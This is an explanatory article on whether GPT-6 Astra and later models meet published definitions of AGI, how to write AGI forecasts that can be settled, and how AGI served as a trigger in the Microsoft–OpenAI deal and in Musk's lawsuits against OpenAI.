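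In its own comparison, AGI Society credits Astra with "prior GPT evidence" on the Turing test, meaning results from earlier OpenAI models. This is a milder case because a newer model can usually do what its predecessor did, and readers can discount the result because it is labeled.

Counting several models together is legitimate if the definition allows it. OpenAI's charter refers to "systems" in the plural, so the company could count its internal model and Astra together. Its claim would then be about OpenAI's technology as a whole, including the internal model, which nobody outside the company could buy.

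Astra also has mathematical results of its own. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this limit to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra helped lower it to 186.

### What Astra's test results measure

On 10 September, AGI Society published a comparison of Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. The tests include the coffee test, the Marcus–Brundage tasks and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which asks whether a machine can do the jobs people do. AGI Society concludes that Astra's results are evidence on several dimensions of general intelligence, that nobody has directly tested Astra on others, and that no generally accepted test of AGI exists.

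Four of the results in the comparison cover mathematics and practical computer work. OpenAI's launch page allows a comparison with the previous model.

| Test | What it tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solving very hard mathematics problems | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks for AI agents, which OpenAI classes as computer use | 53.6% | 59.3% |
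| AutomationBench | Automation tasks with many linked steps, which OpenAI classes as professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |

Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld is not necessarily the share of tasks it finished, because OpenAI reports a "partial score". OpenAI also used a subset of tasks that work without internet access. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol. On its blog, the software company MindStudio takes the jump on AutomationBench as a sign that Astra is much better at linking steps together. That seems right, although Astra still missed more than half of the available marks.

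OpenAI's table gives no human results for any of the four tests, so the scores alone cannot show that Astra is superhuman at mathematics or below human level at office work. Most people could not solve any problem on FrontierMath Tier 4. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench would be below human level if an office worker scored 95%, but above it if the worker scored 30%. Astra was also not the best model on every test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, it scored 57.2% with tools, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

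Other evidence concerns work that is harder to score. According to 虎嗅网, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor with early access, had Astra build a walkable web version of the ancient Library of Alexandria, with scrolls to read and rival accounts of how the library was destroyed. The project combined programming, historical research, design and storytelling.

OpenAI also published a comparison that bears on metacognition. It asked two models to build a job-hunting website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds without asking a question and delivered a finished site. Astra stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. Morris and colleagues consider knowing when to ask for help one of the abilities essential to generality, but this is a single example that OpenAI chose. 虎嗅网 points out that almost all the favourable examples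 came from people with early access or business ties to OpenAI, and that the company edited its demonstration videos, so independent tests deserve more weight.

### The verdicts

The table applies one published definition for each criterion. For task coverage, it uses the "Competent AGI" level of Morris and colleagues. "Untested" means a suitable test is possible but nobody has published a conclusive result. "Untestable" means researchers have no agreed way to find out.

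| Criterion | Definition applied | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task coverage | At least the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Untested | Untested | An agreed task list, with scores for skilled adults |
| Cognitive profile | Full marks on all ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues | Untested | Untested | A complete set of scores, above all for memory storage |
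| Skill acquisition | ARC Prize: any skill a person can acquire, as efficiently as a person | Met for short games, otherwise untested | Met for short games, otherwise untested | Tests of skills that take people weeks or months to learn |
| Economic substitution | OpenAI's charter: outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not met | Not met | Better results than workers across most paid work |
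| Consciousness | Subjective experience | Untestable | Untestable | An agreed test for experience |

Of the criteria Astra fails, it most clearly fails the economic one. The charter's definition includes physical work, so a system that works only on a computer would have to outperform people at a large part of non-physical work to qualify. On the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators accepted Astra's work on only about 21% of freelance projects. If the definition covered only digital work, the verdict would be "untested", because the index is not a representative sample of such work. TechRepublic finds it odd that OpenAI left out GDPval, its own measure of valuable work, while announcing an AGI era.

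Evidence on how much work AI has replaced does not support the claim either. 虎嗅网 cites a European Central Bank survey in which companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff. It also reports that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was 19% lower than expected. That would be a serious effect on young workers, but it is far short of machines doing most paid work.

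The task-coverage verdict is the easiest to change. Under the definition Agüera y Arcas uses, which requires only that a system can take on an open-ended range of tasks, Astra is an AGI, as were much weaker models in 2023. Under Demis Hassabis's standard of "pretty much any cognitive task", the rejected freelance projects show that it isn't. Nobody has tested Astra against the middle standard, which would mean comparing it with skilled adults across a broad, agreed list of tasks. Until someone does, Forrester's "barely competent" is a guess, though it may prove to be a good one.

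The newer models have better scores, but the verdicts don't change. Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 had left them little room to improve on that test, and neither appears to have a published cognitive profile. Both also fell short in Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's tasks, which is further evidence against the economic claim, though from only one workplace. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November could lead to the same pooling error as the proposed Navier–Stokes proof. Anyone who cites the Riemann proof as evidence that Fable 5.2 is an AGI has to show that Fable 5.2, and not another version of Claude, did the work, and has to allow for Levent Alpöge's part in it.

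Three of the five rows therefore need new kinds of tests, not just better models, before anyone could mark them "met" without qualification. A developer could help with two of them fairly quickly by paying an independent group to test its model and a large sample of people on the same tasks.

### How Aguilera Briones judged a similar claim

Aguilera Briones carried out a more formal version of this exercise on the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a "well-educated adult", which he worded himself to represent a common argument. Before judging the claim, he graded the definitions on five questions:

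- Can competent people turn the definition into a test and agree on the result?
- Does it require breadth that nobody can narrow after seeing a system's scores?
- Does it specify whether the system has to act autonomously?
- Does it specify the people or standard for comparison?
- Does the threshold keep the same meaning over time?

| Family of definition | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable |
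|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Capability levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychological testing | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning efficiency | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A sixth family, which holds that no single definition is possible or desirable, scored low on testability and received no other grades. The claim meets only the performance family's criteria, and that family has the worst grades in the table. Aguilera Briones attributes the claim's success there to an ambiguity in the phrase "well-educated adult". A system can win if the comparison covers tasks that the claimant has selected, such as essays and programming. If it covers the adult's whole range of abilities, as in the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues,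 one serious weakness is enough to fail. The claim uses the phrase from this stricter definition but compares the system with adults only on selected tasks.

The verdicts on Astra follow much the same pattern, since only the loosest version of task coverage is met without qualification. The largest change is in learning. Aguilera Briones relied on 2025 competition results, in which the best entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, whereas OpenAI reports 95.0% for Astra. The test conditions differed, but low scores on such puzzles are no longer a reason to reject the claim. He also left the economic verdict open, but the Remote Labor Index and the charter's omission of physical work now justify a firmer answer, at least for these models.

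No one has independently tested his framework. He did all the scoring himself, using sources from 2024 and 2025. He also sorted the definitions into two broader groups, those that reward output and those that reward the abilities behind it, and found the same split. But he acknowledges that this is weak support, because he designed both groupings. Other people would have to score the same definitions to show how much the results depend on his judgment.

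The framework's separate audit of who controls a definition is its most useful part for the September announcements. It covers who wrote the criterion, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may change the rule. OpenAI wrote the charter definition, and Brockman, its president, offered the verdict while launching a product. Huang sells the chips that such products run on. ARC Prize provided an outside check on one ability, but no outside body had the job of certifying the broader claim. Aguilera Briones stresses that a financial interest does not make a verdict false. But such an interest makes it more important for someone else to choose the test and publish the pass mark before the results are known.

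## Writing and reading forecasts of AGI

A forecast such as "AGI by 2030" needs the same details as a claim that AGI has arrived, and changing those details can move the forecast date by decades. A 2023 survey of AI researchers is the best-known example.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. It asked some about high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" without help. It asked others about full automation of labour, meaning that people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

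High-level machine intelligence and full automation should be nearly the same event. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, but the researchers put it 69 years later. A similar survey in 2022 also found a large gap, with dates of 2060 for high-level machine intelligence and 2164 for full automation.

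Nobody has established why the two questions produced different dates, but several explanations are plausible. People asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and named one likely to be among the last automated. This probably made them think of the hardest cases, whereas "every task" may have made people think of AI benchmark problems. Some may also have been thinking of how slowly employers adopt machines, although the definition requires only that the machines could be built. Each researcher answered only one of the two questions, so nobody had to reconcile the dates.

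AI Impacts also varied the form of the question, asking some people for the year by which an event would have a given probability, such as 50%, and others for the probability that it would happen by a given year. People asked for probabilities tend to give answers that imply later dates.

The way an analyst summarises survey answers also affects the forecast. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the distribution instead of a median. Combining answers about tasks and occupations, it puts the chance that full automation is feasible at 20% by 2048 and 80% by 2103. A journalist could therefore cite AI Impacts' work to report either that researchers expect machines to outperform people at everything by 2047 or that they think this is unlikely by 2048.

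### How one difficult task can move the date

Requiring AI to do "every" or "any" task can make the forecast date for AGI later, even when forecasters agree about the technology. Suppose there are 100 tasks, and AI masters five a year from the start of 2024, except for one that it doesn't master until 2060. A definition that requires every task would then put AGI in 2060.

| Definition of AGI | Date reached |
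|---|---|
| Half of the tasks | End of 2033 |
| 90 of the tasks | End of 2041 |
| 99 of the tasks | End of 2043 |
| Any task a person can do | 2060 |

A forecaster who believed all of this could truthfully answer 2033, 2041 or 2060. Faster progress would not necessarily bring the answers closer together. If AI mastered ten tasks a year, it would be able to do half of all the tasks by the end of 2028 and 90 by the end of 2032, but the date for "any task" would still be 2060.

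Uncertainty about individual tasks further lowers the probability of meeting an "any task" definition. If each of the 100 tasks had a 99% chance of being done by 2045, and the chances were independent, there would be only a 37% chance that all of them were done by then. A forecaster who is confident about each task should therefore be much less confident about the whole list.

### Newer expert surveys

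The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys the same group, which includes AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the survey of April and May 2026 defined AGI as AI that surpasses the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median forecast was 2050.

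That is three years later than the 2047 median from 2023, despite the rapid progress in between. The two surveys asked different people about different events, so the later date does not show that experts have become more pessimistic. LEAP's definition is easier to meet in that it leaves out physical work and allows a higher cost. It is harder to meet in that it compares AI with top experts, unless "human workers" in the 2023 question already included the best ones. If it did, any system that met the 2023 definition would also meet LEAP's, and LEAP's date should have been earlier. In that case, the two groups must disagree about something besides the definition.

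Some LEAP percentages are predictions of how many panellists will choose an answer, not probabilities that an event will happen. In one question the panel considered several scenarios for AI in 2030, and the institute's report originally presented 23% as the chance of the "rapid" one. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the forum post that announced the panel, the institute later corrected this to say that the average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would choose "rapid" as the closest match in 2030. If everyone were certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", the probability that a majority would choose it would be zero.

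### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast events and earn a score for accuracy. Journalists and researchers often cite its two long-running questions about AGI, usually without describing what has to happen for them to resolve. The question about a "weakly general" AI, which Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, put to the site's users, requires one system to do four things:

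- pass a Turing test of the kind that would have won the Loebner Silver Prize, an award in a contest for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a hard version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
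- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The question about a "general" AI replaces these with four harder tests. The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to expose it and both sides can send text, images and audio. It has to assemble a complicated model car from instructions, using suitable robotic equipment. It also has to average 90% on exam questions from many subjects, with at least 75% in each, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt. Both questions also require a unified system that could, for example, explain its exam answers and describe what it is doing in the game or with the model car.

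The Decoder reported a median forecast of January 2026 for weakly general AI, about 25 years earlier than the forecast in early 2020. The median for general AI had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 in one year. Since then, neither median has moved steadily in one direction.

| When recorded | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2026 | – |
| September 2025 | April 2027 | – |
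| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | – |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The most recent Metaculus forecasts still span wide ranges of dates. They give a 50% chance that weakly general AI will arrive between September 2026 and November 2029, and a 50% chance that general AI will arrive between March 2028 and October 2036.

Between February 2025 and June 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved later by more than two years, even though AI improved faster than most forecasters had expected. A likely reason is that the forecast depends partly on whether anyone will test a system and announce the result. Few developers have any reason to run 100 hours of play on a 1984 video game, and the Loebner contest has not taken place since 2019.

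People also dispute which tests AI has already passed. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Ethan Mollick counted three of the four as passed: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the pronoun test by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4. That left only the Atari game. But the question requires a single system, and this count pools results from three different models. A newer model could probably pass all three tests, but doubts would remain about the Turing test and the SAT. GPT-4.5 passed its Turing test in five-minute conversations, which may not be equivalent to the Loebner rules. And it would be hard to show that a model trained on much of the internet had seen fewer than ten SAT exams.

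Requiring a "unified" system also does not guarantee generality. A developer could train one language model specifically on SAT questions, pronoun puzzles and the Atari game. The model would be a single network and could explain its answers, but this training would not make it more general.

Even an undisputed pass would show little about a system's ability to do a job. Every test on both lists is short, so a system could pass them all and still be unable to manage a month-long project. Conversely, a system that could do every office job but could not control a robot would not meet the criteria in the question about general AI. It is also unclear how many users forecast the listed tests rather than their own idea of AGI.

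Forecasts of what happens after AGI also depend on how AGI is defined. Users of the site predict that five years after AGI, 39.7% of the US population will be employed and the world economy will be growing at 7.4% a year. Anyone who uses these numbers needs to know which event counts as AGI. The two predictions come from only 28 and 35 forecasters, respectively.

### Combining several tests

When a definition of AGI requires a system to pass several tests, the probability of passing them all is usually lower than the probability of passing each one, by an amount that depends on how the tests are related. Suppose a forecaster gives a system an 80% chance of passing each of four tests by 2030. Its chance of passing all four is about 41% if the tests are independent, but 80% if passing any one guarantees passing the rest.

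- If the results are independent, the chance of passing all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41, or 41%.
- If the tests stand or fall together, so that a system that passes one passes them all, the chance is 80%.
- If at most one test can fail, the four 20% chances of failure add up to 80%, and the chance of passing all four is 20%.

The probability that an AI will pass every test in an AGI forecast usually lies between 41% and 80%, because better models tend to improve at many things at once, but each test has its own obstacles. This probability can't exceed that of the least likely test. If an AI were certain to pass three of the Metaculus tests and had a 50% chance of passing the Atari test, it would have a 50% chance of passing all four.

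### Company leaders' forecasts

The heads of AI companies give earlier dates than most surveyed researchers, but their definitions differ from the researchers' and from each other's.

| Person | Forecast | What the forecast refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | By the end of 2026 | An internal system that Altman would call AGI |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Two or three years from 2026 | "Pretty much any cognitive task" |
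| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Possibly as early as 2026 (made in 2024) | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields |
| Elon Musk, xAI | By the end of 2025 | AI smarter than any human |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | No date | World economic growth of 10% a year |

Altman and Hassabis may expect much the same progress. A system could meet Altman's standard in 2026 but still fail too many ordinary tasks to meet Hassabis's, which might not be met until 2029. Altman's forecast is almost impossible for outsiders to check, because he decides whether the system qualifies and the company need not release it.

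Nadella's benchmark of 10% annual growth in the world economy, which METR lists among definitions based on economic effects, would take much longer to confirm than any of the others. At that rate the world economy would double in a little over seven years. A system could match people at all computer work and still not produce such growth for decades if factories, power stations and regulations changed slowly. If one executive expects AGI soon and another thinks it is far off, they may be using different definitions rather than disagreeing about AI.

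Records of past predictions seem to conflict about how reliable these leaders are. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent forecasts by September 2026 and marked only one as correct, a forecast of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses include Musk's forecast, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. But in a much broader review, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

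Marking forecasts "hit" or "missed" treats a prediction that comes true three months late the same as one that never comes true. It also requires interpreting phrases such as "join the workforce", which one employer might apply to a single useful agent and another only to the replacement of whole teams. Five forecasts chosen because they attracted attention are too few to establish anyone's accuracy.

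People who grade their forecasts carefully can also make vague ones. In his annual *State of AI Report*, the investor Nathan Benaich makes predictions for the next 12 months and scores the previous ones. Lee reports that Benaich counted two hits, five partial hits and three misses among the ten predictions from 2025, under a rule that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. The last of the nine predictions in the October 2026 edition is "AGI 2027". It doesn't define AGI, so Benaich will have to choose a definition a year later, after seeing the results.

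### How to write a question that can be settled

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by making the following choices before anyone gives a probability.

1. **Name the event without using "AGI".** Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast an "Automated Coder". This is the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The event is much clearer than AGI, although no company is likely to face that choice, so a judge would still have to guess what it would do.
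2. **Choose the tests and the pass mark.** State how many tests a system has to pass, whether any are compulsory, and whether one system has to pass them all. Keep the questions private if developers could train on them.
3. **Fix the human baseline.** ARC Prize compares AI with ordinary members of the public, and a baseline of expert players would have produced different scores from the same games.
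4. **Specify the harness, the cost and the number of attempts.** Suppose someone had asked whether an AI would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with a harness that keeps its reasoning would have settled the question as "yes", while no score on the standard harness had reached 90% by early December.
5. **Name a judge.** One market on the prediction site Manifold, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, depended on agreement among "industry experts". A trader refused to bet because such experts are biased, and suggested a testable definition instead. Marcus and Brundage's solution, a panel acceptable to both sides, works better if they choose its members at the start.
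6. **Provide a fallback.** The creator of another market, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, deleted their account. The site then had to ask traders whether to adopt the rules of a different market, after people had already bet money under the old ones. Tests can disappear as well, as the Loebner contest did.
7. **Set the deadline and decide what counts as arrival.** The system might have to exist, be on sale or be in wide use by that date.

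The fallback deserves more thought than it usually gets because it changes the probability. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a test will disappear before the deadline. If the question then resolves as "no", the probability of "yes" can be at most 70%, even if AI is certain to be good enough. Cancelling the question instead keeps the forecast about AI's abilities.

Here is an invented question that follows these rules:

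> By 31 December 2029, will a company sell an AI system that completes at least 50% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index? The system must work without human help and for no more than $150 per project. It gets one attempt at each project and only the tools that ordinary customers receive. Human evaluators must accept the work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The question resolves according to Scale Labs' leaderboard. If Scale Labs stops running the index, three judges named today will apply its last published rules to the same projects. If they cannot get the projects, the question is cancelled.

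Retitling this question "Will AGI arrive by 2029?" would be a mistake, because the index covers only some kinds of remote work and the new title could lead people to forecast something else. Even a precisely worded question can be about an unimportant event, as the Atari game illustrates. A good remedy is to ask several questions about different abilities and publish all the answers.

A consciousness-based definition cannot be repaired in this way, since no judge could settle it.

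### Disagreements about facts and about words

The quickest way to find out why two people give different dates for AGI is to ask both about the same specific events. Suppose two forecasters give these probabilities for the end of 2030.

| Event | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes 80% of the Remote Labor Index | 85% | 80% |
| AI runs a small shop at a profit for a year | 60% | 55% |
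| A robot makes coffee in most strangers' kitchens | 20% | 25% |
| "AGI" | 80% | 15% |

A and B give each event nearly the same chance, differing by no more than five percentage points. Their AGI forecasts differ because A uses "AGI" for a system that can do most computer work, while B also requires physical skill. Comparing definitions for a few minutes might bring those forecasts together, but more evidence about AI would not. If B had given the first event a 20% chance, they would have disagreed about how quickly AI will improve, and the index results would eventually show who was closer.

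Agreement on a date can be just as misleading. Two people may both say 2035 because one expects slow progress and uses a lenient definition, while the other expects fast progress and uses a strict one. Aguilera Briones writes that Google DeepMind's levels, the Hendrycks definition and Chollet's learning efficiency "are not three estimates of one quantity." An average of dates based on all three would therefore not be a forecast of any particular milestone.

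Sarma and colleagues found that people often disagree widely even when they share a definition. Some changes in a forecast fall between a change in definition and a change in expected progress. When Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, he kept the definition of the milestone but lowered the 80% time horizon he thought a system would need to reach it, from three years to one. At his estimated doubling time of four months, going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so this change alone would bring the date forward by roughly six months. The rest of the move came from other revisions, including new models' test results and a faster estimated trend. Kokotajlo and colleagues listed these reasons separately, so readers can accept some and reject others.

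### Todd's scoring of past forecasts

Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review illustrates that people can learn much more from precise questions. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Nobody can score that claim yet, and people may still disagree about it in 2030. But he had also made numerical forecasts on narrower questions, both then and later as a member of LEAP, and could compare them with what happened.

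| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
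| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd concludes that almost everyone underestimated progress, superforecasters and the public more than AI experts. Because the questions had numerical answers, he could also identify two mistakes in his own reasoning, which he could not have done if he had merely predicted "AGI by 2030". He had assumed that progress, which sped up in 2024, would slow about halfway back to the older trend. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. At low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a small early gain can signal a large one later.

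The largest error was about mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers, and their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He reports that AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, although the result still awaited formal validation when he wrote. In November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems, and Williams reported that independent mathematicians had confirmed the proof by computer. The proof came about 28 years before the survey's median date, but a strict judge would need to know how much human help the question allowed before counting it.

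One surprising result does not prove that a forecaster was badly calibrated, since events with a 7% chance sometimes happen. It takes roughly a hundred independent questions to distinguish a forecaster whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time from one whose 70% predictions come true only 60% of the time. AGI will supply only one question under any definition, but a large set of narrower questions provides a track record years earlier.

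Todd's results do not translate directly into a date for AGI. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment so far, but mathematics scores far exceeded their predictions. *AI 2027*, published in 2025 as a scenario of very rapid progress, was too cautious about revenue but overestimated the overall pace of events. It forecast $38 billion in annualised revenue for the largest AI company in September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning around $65 billion, but events overall had moved only 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario.

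Even a revenue forecast should name its data source. Estimates of AI companies' annualised revenue at the end of 2024 ranged from about $4.5 billion to $6.4 billion, a difference large enough to change whether a forecast of later growth looks accurate.

### Whether definitions diverge as AGI gets closer

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argues that the differences between definitions of AGI matter more as AGI gets nearer. Someone in 2000 might have expected a machine in 2025 that could discuss any subject, and machines in 2040 that could do most paid work. Calling both AGI would have done little harm, because the 15-year gap was small compared with the uncertainty about either date. In 2026 the first kind of machine exists and the second does not, so whether AGI has already arrived depends on the definition. The split verdicts on whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI fit this argument well.

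Different definitions of AGI can lead to very different forecast dates even when AGI is still far off. The two wordings in the 2023 survey produced dates 69 years apart, and both dates were decades away. Disagreement among definitions is therefore weak evidence that AGI is close.

The gap in years can also shrink. In October 2025 the two Metaculus medians were more than five and a half years apart, and in the second half of 2026 they were just over three. Faster progress shortens the time between any two thresholds that depend on the same trend. In the example of 100 tasks, the time between doing half of them and doing 90 falls from eight years to four when the pace doubles. If progress is fast enough, a system might meet several definitions within months, and the choice among them would matter mainly to people with a deadline between those dates.

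## Using AGI as a condition in contracts, laws and safety policies

A trigger is a condition in a contract, law or policy that changes rights or duties once it is met. Basing one on AGI raises the same questions as forecasting AGI, but the parties to a vague contract can lose billions of dollars. The best-documented example is a clause that tied Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's technology to the arrival of AGI. It lasted in various forms from 2019 to April 2026, and OpenAI never invoked it.

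### The Microsoft–OpenAI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the AGI clause in the companies' agreement from that phrase to its end. OpenAI later explained that an AGI would be "excluded from IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Microsoft could therefore use OpenAI's earlier models but would have no rights to the AGI itself. This fitted OpenAI's stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, which would be harder if one company already held a licence to it.

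OpenAI let its own board, which had six members when VentureBeat reported on the arrangement, decide whether AGI had arrived. The public test was the charter's definition, which is based on paid work. The nonprofit's board was supposed to serve the mission rather than investors, but OpenAI still stood to gain from finding that AGI had arrived. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, reportedly feared that OpenAI would use one impressive model to declare AGI prematurely (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*). The charter is so vague that OpenAI could have used the same evidence to support either an honest finding of AGI or a self-serving one.

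A more concrete test came to light in December 2024. According to a report by The Information, quoted by Willison, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. This made sense as protection for the investors because it kept the licence in force until the technology could generate those profits.

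The $100 billion profit threshold made much less sense as a measure of intelligence. It came from limits on investors' profits, so if those limits had added up to $50 billion, the same machines would have needed to generate only half as much profit to count as AGI. The phrase "ability to generate" also requires a forecast of future profits. The reported wording sets no period for that forecast, and a system that could earn $5 billion a year would need 20 years to reach $100 billion.

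The next version of the agreement, which OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, still had OpenAI declare AGI but required an independent panel of experts to verify the declaration. The table compares its terms with those of the amendment that followed six months later.

| Subject | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, even after AGI; exclusive rights until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
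| Cloud sales | Exclusive to Microsoft's Azure until AGI for access through programming interfaces | OpenAI may sell all its products on any cloud |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |

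Nolan calls the panel a win for Microsoft because OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. If a company with $60 billion in annual revenue paid its partner 20% of that revenue until AGI was confirmed, a verdict one year earlier would save it $12 billion.

The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out, however, that the companies did not disclose the panel's members, its criteria or the definition, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella made clear in a joint podcast that they had no shared definition. Unless the undisclosed definition was very precise, the result would have depended largely on who was chosen for the panel. Three experts who agreed with Blaise Agüera y Arcas could have verified AGI immediately, while three who held to Demis Hassabis's standard would have refused. Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses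 its meaning* said the arrangement looked like a recipe for "a nasty lawsuit".

In February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. In a joint statement with Microsoft on the same day, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved remained the same. The statement did not include the definition. The Decoder notes that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months before the companies announced an agreement that depended on it.

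The amendment of 27 April 2026 ended the payments' dependence on AGI. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, subject to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison reads this phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and so does The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. The companies reportedly renegotiated because OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud and Microsoft was concerned that this might breach their contract. Greg Brockman spoke of an AGI era that September, but the payments no longer depended on whether AGI had arrived.

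### Musk's request to a court

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, tried to have a court apply the exclusion. In his first lawsuit, filed in California in February 2024, he asked for "a judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence" and that it was therefore outside Microsoft's licence. Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* noted that it was unclear how a court or jury could decide this. Musk withdrew the suit just before a scheduled hearing, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against ChatGPT-maker OpenAI without explanation*.

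He sued again that August, this time in federal court. HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal* (2024) reproduces the relevant part of the complaint. Musk asked the court to declare the Microsoft licence void or, if it was valid, to declare that GPT-4, GPT-4T, GPT-4o and OpenAI's other "next generation large language models" were AGI. The last phrase included no model names or end date, so the declaration might have covered systems that nobody had yet tested.

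OpenAI, whose mission is to build AGI, denied Musk's claim that it had done so. Musk by then ran a competing AI company.

Musk's case against OpenAI ended without a ruling on whether any model was AGI. In May 2025, Judge Gonzalez Rogers (2025), in *Elon Musk, et al., v. OpenAI, Inc., et al*, ruled on some claims and put others on hold. Only two of the 26 claims in Musk's amended complaint went to trial, according to Mekelburg and Burnson (2026), in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*. These were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, and neither required a finding about AGI. In May 2026, a jury took two hours to conclude that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune (2026). The judge dismissed the case, and Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

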